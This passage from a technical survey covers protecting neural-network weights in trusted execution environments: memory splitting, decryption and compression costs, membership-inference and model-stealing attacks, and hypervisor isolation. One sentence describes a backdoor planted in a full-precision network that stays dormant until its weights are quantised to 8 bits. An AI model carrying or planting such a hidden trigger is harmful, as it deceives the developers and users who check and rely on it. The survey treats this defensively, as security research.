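| Second, 224 × 224 grid, 64 channels in and out | 134.9 | 14.2 | 0.9 |
| Last, 14 × 14 grid, 512 channels in and out | 13.2 | 0.4 | 9.4 |

Splitting by row works best for early layers and splitting by channel for late ones. By the same arithmetic, a program that chose the better method for each layer could run all of VGG-16, uncompressed, in about 3 MiB plus code, compared with 17.7 MB for Deep Compression with 8-bit activations in the earlier estimate. The middle convolutions, which have 256 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, would need the most memory. The program would have to move a lot of data, because most activations would leave secure memory and come back,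 and all 552 MB of weights would come in for every image.

The order of computation also affects memory use and loading. Yang and colleagues finish one output channel before starting the next. The output then takes little space, but a program that can't hold the whole input must reload it for every output channel. For VGG-16's second convolution, that would mean loading 12.25 MiB of input 64 times, a total of 784 MiB. They blame repeated loading for the slowdown of AlexNet, the largest of their four networks.

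*Confidential Execution of Deep Learning Inference at the Untrusted Edge* (Islam, Zamani and colleagues, 2023) presents T-Slices, a system that also cuts networks into small pieces for TrustZone. According to Yang and colleagues, T-Slices can't run all of VGG-16 because the network's peak memory is around 923 MB. That is about 371 MB more than the weights, so activations and scratch data probably account for much of the difficulty, and cutting up the weights doesn't shrink those.

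VanNostrand and colleagues also proposed changing the network by splitting its later layers into several independent branches, with each neuron taking input only from its own branch. With four branches, two layers of 4,096 neurons need four blocks of 1,024 × 1,024 weights between them, a quarter of the usual number. This resembles structured pruning built in before training, and the developer would likewise have to check its effect on accuracy. VanNostrand and colleagues did not test the design.

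### Page thrashing in Intel enclaves

Truong and colleagues studied splitting by row in *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, using Intel enclaves on cloud servers. These enclaves handle memory shortages differently from embedded boards.

An Intel enclave can use more memory than the processor protects because the operating system moves 4 KB pages out to ordinary memory to make room. The processor encrypts each page on its way out, then decrypts and checks it on its way back. Page thrashing happens when a program keeps needing pages that were just moved out.

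Convolutions cause much of the paging. The scratch buffer for VGG-16's second convolution takes 110 MiB, and a simple routine that computes one filter at a time reads the whole buffer 64 times. In a 28 MB enclave, most pages are evicted before the next filter needs them, so the processor may have to load up to 6.9 GiB for this one layer.

Unmodified VGG-16 ran up to 26 times slower in a 28 MB enclave. Splitting by row and shrinking the fully connected weights cut the slowdown to as little as 1.09 times. Splitting by channel works well only while the output fits in the enclave, because the program updates the whole output for every input channel. Splitting by row finishes each part of the output in one pass, so its running time stays steady when the output is much larger than the enclave.

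Trusted applications in OP-TEE usually can't overflow in this way. When Babar and Hasan (2024) tried to load a large model on a Raspberry Pi in *DeepTrustRT*, the call to the trusted application failed. A developer on such a board therefore has to split the network to run it at all, so the 26-fold slowdown is a poor guide to how much time splitting would save there.

### What it costs to decrypt the weights

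Splitting by row doesn't help with fully connected layers, where Truong and colleagues found that decrypting weights took most of the time.

Decrypting weights slows fully connected layers more than convolutions because the program uses each weight fewer times. In a convolution on a 56 × 56 grid, each weight takes part in 3,136 multiplications per image, so the time to decrypt it hardly matters. In a fully connected layer, the program decrypts a 4-byte weight, multiplies with it once and discards it.

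VanNostrand and colleagues measured the separate costs on a Raspberry Pi 3 Model B. Switching between the normal and secure worlds took 75.1 microseconds on average, and decryption took 163.7 nanoseconds per block. They then estimated the cost of loading LeNet, a small digit-reading network, one layer at a time:

11 layers × 2 switches × 75.1 µs + 191,790 bytes × 163.7 ns = 33.05 ms

LeNet ran in 8.23 ms in the normal world, so the paper puts the overhead at four times the original running time. But its formula multiplies a cost per block by a number of bytes. If a block is 16 bytes, as in AES, the most widely used cipher, decryption takes 2.0 ms instead of 31.4 ms and the total overhead is 3.6 ms, or 44%. The smaller figure seems more likely because it implies a plausible decryption speed of about 98 MB per second.

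Either way, switching worlds took only 1.7 ms for the whole network, so most of the two seconds per load in Hu and colleagues' tests must come from something else.

The Raspberry Pi 3 Model B also lacks the address space controller that separates secure memory from normal memory. Experiments on it can show how much time and memory a method needs, but the board would not keep the weights secret. The same probably applies to the closely related Model B+.

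### Why compression still helps

Decryption time grows with the number of bytes, which is why halving the bits in the fully connected layers roughly halved the running time in the tests by Truong and colleagues. They also measured the accuracy that fewer bits cost:

| Bits per weight, before and after | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 32, uncompressed | 70.4% |
| 32 to 4 | 68.1% |
| 32 to 2 | 26.7% |

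They describe the accuracy at 4 bits as within 2% of the original, but it is 2.3 points lower. Better methods can probably avoid most of this loss, as Deep Compression did on VGG-16 with 5-bit codes.

Compression is therefore useful even when the network never has to fit in secure memory all at once. Using the decryption speed of 98 MB per second estimated above, loading all of VGG-16's weights for one image would take:

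| Form of the weights | Size | Decryption time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 bits | 552 MB | 5.6 s |
| 8 bits | 138 MB | 1.4 s |
| 4 bits | 69 MB | 0.7 s |
| Deep Compression | 11.3 MB | 0.1 s |

The last row leaves out the time for Huffman decoding. The developer has to compress the weights before encrypting them, because encrypted data looks random and doesn't compress.

The gain is smaller for networks that are mostly convolutions. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, or 102 MB in floating point, and decrypting them at the same speed takes about a second. Hu and colleagues needed 15 seconds to run a pruned version on a Raspberry Pi. Reducing the weights to 4 bits would save less than a second of decryption, so the total time would change little unless the arithmetic also became much faster.

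### Loading the weights once

Xie and colleagues object to loading in pieces because the program has to transfer the whole network for every image. They enlarged secure memory on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ until whole networks fitted. The trusted application decrypts the weights once, when it builds the network, and keeps them until it has processed all the images.

They found that small loads can be slow because each call to a trusted application released and rebuilt the page tables that map its memory. A call took 1.97 ms with 16 MB of secure memory and 57.08 ms with 500 MB. They changed OP-TEE to build the tables once per session, which cut each call to 0.14 ms regardless of memory size. This is safe only if a single trusted application runs at a time, because OP-TEE rebuilds the tables to stop several threads from blocking one another.

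The size of the shared buffer determines the number of calls. For ResNet-18, Xie and colleagues fitted a curve to the time needed to transfer all the weights:

time in seconds = 179.42 × x^(−0.82)

Here x is the buffer size in units of 4 KB. With a single 4 KB buffer, loading the 44 MB of weights needs about 11,000 calls. At the 145 MB of secure memory that ResNet-18 requires, each call without the faster page tables takes about 16.7 ms, or roughly 180 seconds in total. The calls therefore took up almost all of the 179 seconds. With the 776 KB buffer that Xie and colleagues recommend, the transfer took 2.4 seconds.

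Running ResNet-18 on one image took 18.7 seconds. If secure memory could not keep the weights, sending them again each time would add about 13% to that time, which is fairly little for this network. Reloading would matter more if the arithmetic were faster or the network had large fully connected layers.

Their main result, a speedup of 3.13 times, also has little to do with memory. A more aggressive compiler setting made the networks 2.54 times faster on average, and a small maths library brought the total to 3.13. They also compare their system with one that, like *DarkneTZ*, protects only the last layer. That version took 52.8 seconds for ResNet-18, although it ran almost entirely in the normal world and should have been fast, so it probably lacked the new compiler setting.

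One of their fixes was to stop Darknet from giving every weight a random starting value when it builds a layer, since the trained weights overwrite these values. In the secure world, this cut the time to build ResNet-18 from 1,036 seconds to 3.1 seconds. Without the fix, a program that rebuilt its layers at every load would repeat this wasted work for every image.

### A test in which loading saved little memory

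Liu, Chen and colleagues at Northwestern University reached a much more negative conclusion in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE* (2023). On a Raspberry Pi 3 Model B, they ran a network with three layers of weights that recognises handwritten digits, and swapped layers between the trusted application and OP-TEE's encrypted storage. The table gives their results for batches of 100 images. The memory figures exclude the images.

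| Layers in memory at once | Time | Average memory | Peak memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three (no swapping) | 399.5 s | 2.69 MB | 3.25 MB |
| Two | 8,409.7 s | 2.00 MB | 4.51 MB |
| One | 5,972.2 s | 1.67 MB | 4.51 MB |

Loading one layer at a time lowered average memory use but made the program 15 times slower and raised its peak memory by 39%. Secure memory has to hold the peak, so the lower average doesn't help a developer with a fixed region. Loading two layers at a time was slower than loading one because the program swapped some layers unnecessarily.

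These results are weak evidence about running a trained network, because Liu and colleagues measured training. Training changes the weights, so the program has to write each layer back as well as read it. Writing was much slower than reading, probably because OP-TEE deletes and recreates the stored object each time. A program that only runs the network never writes weights back, and it can read them from shared memory instead of from a file.

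The memory result has two causes. The first layer holds 50,176 of the network's 52,544 weights, about 95%, so loading the other two separately could save almost no memory. Each transfer also needed a buffer as large as the layer, which doubled the layer's memory. Liu and colleagues suggest moving a layer in sections, which needs more storage calls. For a trained network, the developer can avoid the second copy by leaving the encrypted weights in shared memory and decrypting them block by block. Wilson and colleagues also pass weights through shared memory, because it does not count towards the limit on secure memory.

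Liu's results differ from those of Xie and colleagues and of Truong and colleagues mostly because the amount of useful work done per load differs. In Liu's network, each training batch used the weights for only 100 images between slow storage accesses. ResNet-18 does many more multiplications with each weight, and Truong's 1.09 comes from a server program that had stopped pages from moving back and forth. A developer should therefore measure the bytes moved, the time per load and the arithmetic per byte on the actual network.

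### Grouping layers when there are deadlines

Babar and Hasan studied devices such as drones, which run several networks that must each finish by a deadline. Their first method loads one layer at a time, and their second groups as many layers as fit, including layers from different networks. For a set of 25 tasks that kept the processor half busy, grouping cut the number of switches between the normal and secure worlds by a factor of up to 11.12. It also let up to three times as many sets of tasks meet all their deadlines.

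OP-TEE does not interrupt one network inside the secure world to let a more urgent one in, so loading the biggest possible group of layers can make another task late. The fastest schedule for one network may therefore not be the best for the device.

They also used Deep Compression to make any oversized layer fit. A 20 MB layer, for example, has to shrink to 70% of its size to fit in 14 MB. They define the compression rate as the original size divided by the compressed size, so the rate should be 1.43, but their procedure sets it to 0.7, which would make the layer bigger. The procedure also uses the layer's size after Huffman coding, which is usually smaller than the memory the layer needs while it runs.

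### Matching the pieces to the encrypted blocks

Protected weights often come with check values that show whether anyone has altered them. Each value covers a block of data, so the device has to read the whole block even if it needs only a few bytes. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) identifies this extra reading as a major overhead when pieces of a network don't line up with the blocks. The paper covers special-purpose chips that read protected data from ordinary memory, but the same problem can arise in a trusted application.

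If the last convolution of VGG-16 is split by input channel, each channel needs nine weights from each of 512 filters, or 18 KiB in total. Most frameworks store filters one after another, so these weights are spread over the whole layer. With 4 KiB encrypted blocks, the program would decrypt about 2 MiB to load one channel's weights, and about 1 GiB to load all the channels of the 9 MiB layer in turn. Reordering the weights by input channel before encryption avoids the extra decryption without affecting accuracy.

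Faster decryption would also shorten loading time. *Tessera* (2026) describes hardware that decrypts weights directly into an accelerator's on-chip memory at a projected 22.1 GB per second. At that speed, decrypting all of VGG-16's weights would take about 25 ms. Memory allocation and reading from flash also delay the loading of language models, according to Wang and colleagues in *TZ-LLM*.

### Compression against splitting in recent tests

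Wilson and colleagues compared their compressed vision transformer, which runs entirely in secure memory, with the uncompressed network and with methods that move part of the computation to the normal world, where it is exposed. All of them used the same vector instructions. The compressed network took 1.08 seconds per image, and the alternatives took between 1.46 and 3.13 seconds. None of the alternatives loaded a network in pieces while keeping it entirely in the secure world, so the test doesn't show whether compression or loading in pieces is faster.

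The program frees each intermediate result as soon as the last layer that needs it has read it, which lowers peak memory without changing the network.

A program on a microcontroller can compute directly with ordinary weights in flash, but it has to decrypt encrypted ones first. Kiri and colleagues point out that decrypting a stored model into secure RAM creates a second copy, which in their example takes 76 KB and does not fit. Decrypting one layer at a time would reduce the extra copy to the size of the largest layer. Storing that layer's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve it, provided the program doesn't expand the whole layer before multiplying.

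## What the extra layers protect, and what compression changes

Compressing a network and loading it in pieces both let a trusted application protect more layers. How much the extra layers help depends on the attack. Hiding a single layer can defeat one kind of membership inference, but model stealing can succeed even when more than 85% of the weights are hidden.

### The last layer and membership inference

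DarkneTZ splits a network at a point that the model's owner chooses. The normal world runs the early layers and passes their final activations to the trusted application, which runs the remaining layers.

Mo and colleagues timed this system on the HiKey 960 and tested its protection on a server. Their attacker reads the activations of every exposed layer and, if the last layer is exposed, also computes the loss and its gradients. A classifier learns from these values to tell training images from new ones. For CIFAR-100, the attacker had 25,000 training images and 5,000 new ones, more than most real attackers would have. The test used 5,000 other images of each kind.

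The measure was precision, the share of images that the attacker labels as training images that really are. Guessing gives 50%.

| Data and network | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Attack precision, nothing hidden | Attack precision, last layer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-7 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
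| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-7 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-110 | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% |

Hiding the last layer made this attack no better than guessing on every network. Hiding the first layers made no significant difference. The Tiny ImageNet networks leaked little even before any layers were hidden, probably because they were only 8 or 9 points more accurate on their training images than on new ones. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, this gap was 53 points. The gap is only a rough guide to leakage, since ResNet-110 leaked slightly more than AlexNet on CIFAR-100 even though its gap was half as large.

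Mo and colleagues also kept only the final scores under the trusted application's control and tried returning the top class, the top five classes, or all classes. Each option reduced the attack to about 50%. They describe the last two options once as returning the scores and once as returning only the ranking, which matters because Yang and colleagues' shadow-model attack worked well from the scores alone. A developer who wants to be safe should return only the label. Zhang and colleagues, in *No Privacy Left Outside*, checked 24 popular Android apps and found that all of them already return only the label.

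### What hiding layers costs

The cost of DarkneTZ depends on what the device is doing:

- Running a network with only the last layer hidden took about 3% more processor time on the small networks, and under 2% more on six larger ImageNet networks.
- Training with as many layers hidden as secure memory could hold took 10% more.
- Running a network once, from a cold start, with as many layers hidden as possible took up to 10 times as much.

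The overhead of up to 10% given in the paper's abstract for using all the secure memory applies only to training. Mo and colleagues attribute the tenfold increase to starting the trusted application, loading its libraries and allocating secure memory. In one test, processor time rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, mostly in the part that includes the secure world. They report that later images add no overhead if the application keeps running, so a developer should start it before the first image arrives.

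The 3% figure is a poor guide to how much time hiding more layers adds on slower hardware. On Yang and colleagues' Raspberry Pi, AlexNet took 2.8 times as long with three layers in secure memory as with none.

### Later tests found weaker protection

Zhang and colleagues repeated the membership test with a different attack. The attacker sees only the labels the protected network returns and uses them to train a copy of the network, starting from the exposed weights. The attacker then looks for signs of membership in the copy's scores. The table gives the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing is again 50% accurate.

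| Network | Nothing hidden | Last layer hidden | Everything hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 78.32% | 63.27% | 50.00% |
| ResNet18 | 82.75% | 81.10% | 50.00% |
| VGG-16 | 81.22% | 78.63% | 50.00% |

These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with the precision that Mo and colleagues measured. Hiding the last layer helped AlexNet but did almost nothing for the two deeper networks, probably because the exposed layers were also trained on the private images and carry traces of them into the copy. The DarkneTZ tests did not cover this route.

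Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *TensorShield* that hiding only the final classifier was often enough for simple networks, but that in more complex ones the layers before it also revealed membership in the training data. Yang and colleagues saw no benefit in hiding more than three layers, but their attacker worked with gradients and did not rebuild the network.

*SelTZ* (2024) describes a way to cover more layers without compressing them. It splits the weights inside a layer, for example by keeping the largest ones in the secure world. Each world computes its share of the layer's sums, and the secure world adds the two and applies the ReLU, so the finished activations never leave it. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, this cut the secure memory for AlexNet from 7.46 MB under DarkneTZ to 2.80 MB, and the attack's accuracy fell from 91% to about 50%. But the attacker in this test used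 only activations, which SelTZ hides. An attacker who also used the exposed weights might do better.

### Why exposed layers help an attacker rebuild the hidden ones

Most developers fine-tune a public network, meaning they download it and continue its training on their own data. An attacker can download the same public network, copy the exposed layers from the device into it and keep the public layers in place of the hidden ones. The attacker then labels a small set of images by running them through the protected network and trains the copy on them.

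On CIFAR-100, ResNet18's output layer has 512 × 100 = 51,200 of the network's about 11.2 million weights. If only this layer is hidden, the attacker starts with more than 99.5% of the right weights, so the copy needs little training. Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to less than 1% of the training data, which is fewer than 500 images for CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copy.

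| Network, CIFAR-100 | Nothing hidden | Last layer hidden | Everything hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.60% | 41.57% | 10.68% |
| ResNet18 | 81.63% | 70.11% | 15.41% |
| VGG-16 | 72.78% | 63.68% | 10.93% |

The last column is the accuracy of an attacker who starts from the public network and has none of the private weights.

The other ways of splitting a network that Zhang and colleagues tested did no better on average. These methods hid the first four layers, the largest 1% of the weights, a random fifth of the layers, or only the non-linear steps such as ReLU, with the exposed weights disguised. Across three networks and four datasets, stolen copies were 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as when everything was hidden, compared with 4.3 times with no protection.

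### How much of the network has to be hidden

Zhang and colleagues then hid more and more of each network until the attacks did no better than against a fully hidden one. They measured the share of the network's arithmetic that had to move into secure memory and averaged it over the 12 combinations of network and dataset.

| Hidden first | Against membership inference | Against model stealing |
| --- | --- | --- |
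| Last layers | 16.5% | 82.1% |
| First layers | 68.5% | 94.9% |
| Largest weights | 56.1% | 90.6% |
| Random middle layers | 42.3% | 95.4% |

Protecting a network from its last layers backwards requires hiding the least arithmetic against both membership inference and model stealing, so DarkneTZ splits the network in the right place. Hiding between 3% and 24% of the arithmetic was enough against membership inference, but model stealing required putting the whole network in secure memory in 8 of the 12 cases. For AlexNet, the share needed against model stealing was 100% on the two CIFAR datasets and 39% on the other two, and Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict this share without running the attack.

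The share of arithmetic also understates the memory needed. The 24% for ResNet18 matches the last of its four stages and the output layer, which together hold about 8.4 million weights, three quarters of the network.

### Hiding selected weights

Sun and colleagues object to hiding whole blocks of consecutive layers. They score each set of weights, such as one convolution, by multiplying two numbers. The first measures how much the set's changes reduced the loss during training, averaged over its weights. The second measures how different the set has become from its counterpart in the public network, by comparing which parts of an image each responds to. A set that still works like the public version scores low, because an attacker can download something equivalent. They hide sets from the highest score down until a simulated theft works about as badly as it would against a fully hidden network.

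For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, hiding four deep layers that held over 85% of the weights did not stop model stealing, but hiding about 8% of the weights, chosen from different depths, did. On the HiKey 960, the system took 0.124 seconds per image, compared with 0.299 seconds for an existing method that runs the whole network in the secure world.

Protecting only chosen layers looks like a better use of a small secure memory than compression. However, the chosen layers are scattered, so data has to cross between the secure and normal worlds more often, and the early layers have large activations. Sun and colleagues also enlarged secure memory to 64 MB on the HiKey and 32 MB on a Raspberry Pi. The guarantee also depends on how well the simulated theft represents a real attack. The remaining 92% of the weights were still trained on private data, and a better attack might make more use of them.

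### Keeping private training out of the exposed layers

Zhang and colleagues argue that every scheme that trains a network first and splits it afterwards has this weakness, because training on private data changes weights everywhere. Their alternative, TEESlice, splits the network before private training. The exposed part is a public network that the developer never changes. The private part is a set of small added layers, called slices, which take the output of one public layer and feed a later one. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the public layer it runs alongside.

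The developer first trains the network with many slices. Each slice has a learned factor that multiplies its output, much like the batch normalisation factors in Network Slimming. The software removes the slices with the smallest factors, retrains the rest and repeats this as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original network's.

The graphics processor runs the public layers, but their inputs depend on the private slices, so the secure world has to disguise them. It adds a random mask to each value and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime number. Suppose the value is 37, the mask 240 and the prime 257. The graphics processor receives 37 + 240 − 257 = 20. If the layer multiplies by 3, the processor returns 60. The secure world subtracts 3 × 240 = 720 to get −660, then adds 257 three times to get 111, which is 3 × 37.

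Each mask is safe to use only once, and someone has to compute the layer's response to it in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in language-model systems that prepare such masks ahead of time.

TEESlice brought membership inference down to 50% in all 12 cases, and the stolen ResNet18 copy for CIFAR-100 was 10.90% accurate. The secure world did about 5% of the arithmetic on average. The claim that TEESlice loses no accuracy is too strong. The average change was small, but ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.94% to 76.79%. The speed tests used a desktop computer with an Intel enclave and a separate graphics card, so they are weak evidence of its speed on phones.

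*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to language models with LoRA, a training technique that leaves the public weights unchanged and adds pairs of thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 pair has 65,536. Adding such pairs to two matrices in each of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 blocks would add 4.2 million weights, which take up 8 MiB at 16 bits. The private part of the model could then fit on a board too small to hold the rest, although secure memory would also need room for activations.

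These methods need a public network that suits the task and a developer who controls the training. If the network is already trained, or was trained from scratch on private data, every weight is private. The weights in the branch that TBNet leaves outside secure memory are also private, because the developer trains that branch on private data.

### Disguising the exposed weights

Developers can also scramble the weights they leave outside secure memory and undo the effect in the secure world. This would protect every layer without storing it in secure memory, but attackers have repeatedly undone the scrambling. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the weights scrambled by ShadowNet, one such system, again with the help of a public network.

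Similar attacks and defences have now been developed for language models. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI, describe ArrowMatch, an attack on schemes that reorder and rescale the columns of a weight matrix. Neither operation changes a column's direction, so an attacker can match the disguised columns to those of a public model. ArrowCloak counters this by adding a shared vector that changes the columns' directions. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then broke ArrowCloak by exploiting the simple pattern that this addition leaves across the matrix.

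*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) expresses the common disguises in one algebraic form, derives a systematic attack on all of them and proposes two further operations to resist it. *Amulet* (2025) gives a proof that its disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, and takes at most 4.8 times as long as an unprotected graphics processor. Given this record, developers should be wary of any disguise without such a proof.

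### The memory each aim needs

The table applies these results to ResNet18 with 100 classes. It gives the size of the weights to hide, in MiB.

| Aim | Part to hide | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop membership inference by an attacker who only observes the exposed layers | Output layer | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Stop membership inference by an attacker who rebuilds the network | Last stage and output layer | 32.2 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
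| Stop model stealing, hiding the last layers first | Whole network | 42.8 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Stop model stealing, hiding selected weights | About 8% of the weights | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Mo and colleagues did not test ResNet18, so the first row assumes that it behaves like their networks.

Compression makes the biggest difference on a board like the HiKey 960, where a trusted application has 14 MiB. In floating point, even the last stage of ResNet-18 doesn't fit. Quantising to 8 bits barely affects accuracy, and the whole network then fits with 3.3 MiB left over. With 32 × 32 images, activations and scratch data take less than 1 MiB of that, so there should be enough room for code. Eight-bit weights therefore let the developer hide the whole network instead of one layer, which is the only change in the table that stops model stealing without a search for the critical weights.

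On the Grapeboard, which has 5 MiB of secure memory, compression makes room for a second layer, or perhaps a third. That may weaken membership inference, but judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, it would do little against model stealing. A developer with so little memory who wants to protect the model itself would probably do better to hide selected weights or use small private slices, and then compress those.

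### Membership inference on compressed networks

The comparisons so far assume that a compressed network leaks as much as the original, which is disputed for pruning. *Against Membership Inference Attack: Pruning is All You Need* (2020) proposes pruning as a defence. Yuan and Zhang, in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning* (2022), treat pruned networks as targets that need their own defences.

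Pruning could either reduce or increase how much a network memorises individual images. A network with fewer weights has less capacity to memorise them, but developers usually retrain the remaining weights on the same images, sometimes for longer than the original training, as Han and colleagues did with AlexNet. The result probably depends on how heavily the developer prunes and how long the retraining lasts.

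A developer can get a first indication by measuring the gap between accuracy on training images and on new images, before and after pruning. If the gap has grown, the pruned network has probably memorised more. The gap is a rough guide, so a membership attack on the pruned network is also worth running before release.

Ordinary 8-bit rounding changes a network's outputs so little that it probably has little effect on membership leakage. Coarser rounding could blur the differences between training images and new ones, but it also reduces accuracy. Yang and colleagues' attack-aware scales helped on some networks but barely on others.

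Quantisation does not protect exposed layers from being copied either. An attacker who copies the 4-bit ResNet-18 from Nagel and colleagues' tests gets a smaller file and a network whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the original's.

Huang and colleagues describe a different risk, in which an attacker can plant a hidden response in a full-precision network. The response stays dormant until someone rounds the weights to 8 bits, so checks on the original network find nothing. A developer who builds on a public network should therefore test the quantised version that will run on the device.

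### Timing, memory accesses and skipped zeros

Isolation hides the contents of secure memory, but an attacker who controls the normal world can still time each call to the trusted application. On typical Cortex-A chips, the two worlds also share the processor's caches, so an attacker may see roughly which addresses the secure world used. The usual assumptions exclude such side channels, but these attacks are practical enough to take seriously. Huang and colleagues list one that identifies a network's architecture from a phone's power consumption, and another that uses traces in the cache.

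For an ordinary network, these attacks mostly reveal the architecture, because an ordinary matrix routine performs the same multiplications in the same order whatever the weights are. This is a limited loss, since Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues already assume that the attacker knows the architecture.

A sparse routine's memory accesses depend on which weights were kept. In the small layer used earlier to explain Deep Compression, each neuron keeps two of its six weights. The first neuron reads inputs 3 and 6, and the second reads inputs 2 and 5. Someone who could see these accesses would know which weights survived pruning, though not their values. All four neurons take the same time, but if they kept different numbers of weights, timing alone could reveal those numbers.

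Skipping zero activations creates a further problem, because the zeros depend on the input as well as the weights. ReLU outputs zero whenever a neuron's sum is negative, so an attacker who chooses the inputs and can tell how many outputs are zero learns something about the weights. Hua, Zhang and Suh raised this problem in 2018 for accelerator chips that skip zeros when they access memory. Work on attacks that waste a phone's battery supports the link between zeros and running time. According to Huang and colleagues, attackers can train a network to produce fewer zeros, which makes it slower and more power-hungry on accelerators that skip them but may have no effect on other chips.

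The risk varies with the method of compression:

| Method | What timing or memory accesses could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Removing whole channels | The number of channels left |
| Ordinary 8-bit or 4-bit weights | The layer sizes and perhaps the bit width |
| Removing single weights, with a sparse routine | How many weights each neuron kept, and which inputs they use |
| Keeping a fixed number of weights in every group | The positions within a group, if the attacker can see such fine detail |
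| Huffman coding | The compressed length of each block |
| Skipping zero activations | The number of zeros, which depends on the input and the weights |

Structured pruning and quantisation are the safest choices because the resulting network runs on ordinary routines. Keeping a fixed number of weights per group is a reasonable compromise. With 8-bit activations, a group of 16 inputs takes 16 bytes. If the program stores the group within one 64-byte cache line, an attacker who can see only which lines the program uses cannot tell which of the 16 inputs it read.

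Encryption hides a file's contents but not its length, so compressing and encrypting each pruned layer as a separate file reveals roughly how many weights that layer kept. Padding the files to standard sizes hides this and requires only extra storage.

SelTZ shows that skipping zeros can also be harmless. Its secure-world routine skips the positions whose weights are in the normal world, and the attacker can already see those positions. When a pruned layer is entirely inside secure memory, the positions of its zeros are secret. A program can hide them by doing the same work for every position, but it loses the speedup from sparsity. It can still save memory if it reads every input and multiplies by zero wherever no weight is stored.

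## Enlarging the protected memory, or keeping the network out of it

Compression, loading in pieces and hiding selected layers all treat the size of secure memory as fixed. Three recent systems avoid that limit. Two run on phone-class chips and give a whole network hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes of protected memory, along with access to the chip's neural accelerator. The third runs on a microcontroller and keeps the inference code out of the secure world.

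### A protected virtual machine in the normal world

A hypervisor is a program that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems, and divides the real memory among them. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ASGARD*, use a hypervisor to isolate a neural network on existing Arm chips without changing any secure-world software.

ASGARD builds on protected KVM, an Android hypervisor in two parts. The larger part runs in the main operating system, where it schedules virtual machines and allocates memory. The smaller part has more privilege than the operating system and decides who may read each page of memory. The protection holds even if an attacker controls the larger part.

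Each page belongs to only one of the main operating system, a virtual machine or the small hypervisor. The processor translates each address twice, first with a table that the operating system controls and then with one that only the hypervisor can change. If the main operating system tries to read a virtual machine's page, the second translation fails. The operating system can reclaim the page at any time, but the hypervisor wipes it first.

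This protection works page by page, so it needs neither a contiguous region nor memory reserved at boot. Moon and colleagues gave each virtual machine 512 MB in their tests, about 35 times the memory a trusted application had on the HiKey 960 in *DarkneTZ*.

The accelerator reads memory directly, bypassing the processor's tables. A separate unit, the IOMMU, translates addresses for such devices, and in ASGARD only the small hypervisor controls it. The virtual machine uses the accelerator as follows:

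1. It asks the hypervisor for the accelerator.
2. If no other virtual machine is using the accelerator, the hypervisor gives it access to the virtual machine's memory and gives the virtual machine access to its control registers.
3. The virtual machine runs the network with the manufacturer's own driver.
4. When the virtual machine releases the accelerator, the hypervisor removes the access and resets the device so that no weights remain in its registers.

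### ASGARD's speed and the code it relies on

The tests used Rockchip's RK3588S, a chip with a built-in accelerator. The accelerator does not support some of a network's operations, so these have to run on the processor. Each time work passes to the processor, the accelerator sends an interrupt, which goes to the main operating system first, so the processor has to leave the virtual machine and come back. Moon and colleagues reduced these exits by reordering the network so that unsupported operations run together where they don't depend on each other.

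| Network | Exits, usual order | Added time, usual order | Exits, reordered | Added time, reordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1.39% | 1 | no change |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 2.62% | 10 | no change |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 3.47% | 2 | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 2.11% | 10 | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 15.16% | 16 | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 33.88% | 20 | 3.26% |

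The protected SSD-MobileNetV1 ran slightly faster than the unprotected one, probably because only the protected version used the new order. If so, the gain came from the reordering, which an unprotected program could use too.

MobileNetV1 took 2.01% longer than without protection, including the time to hand over the accelerator. It was 4.3 times as fast as a simulated version of ShadowNet, the system that scrambles the exposed weights. These times don't include passing the image in or the result out.

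The protection relies on a lot of code. The hypervisor had 12,000 lines, and ASGARD adds about 2,200, mostly to control the IOMMU. The virtual machine contains a stripped-down Linux kernel, the accelerator's driver and the program that runs the network. Its image takes 17.4 MB, more than all the secure memory on the HiKey 960 used in *DarkneTZ*. A bug in the virtual machine's code could expose the model, but the hypervisor would still protect the other virtual machines.

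Developers also have to trust the secure world, because it can read all normal memory. Moon and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model. The main operating system can still see the accelerator's interrupts and time the gaps between them, which may reveal the network's architecture.

### Secure memory that grows and shrinks

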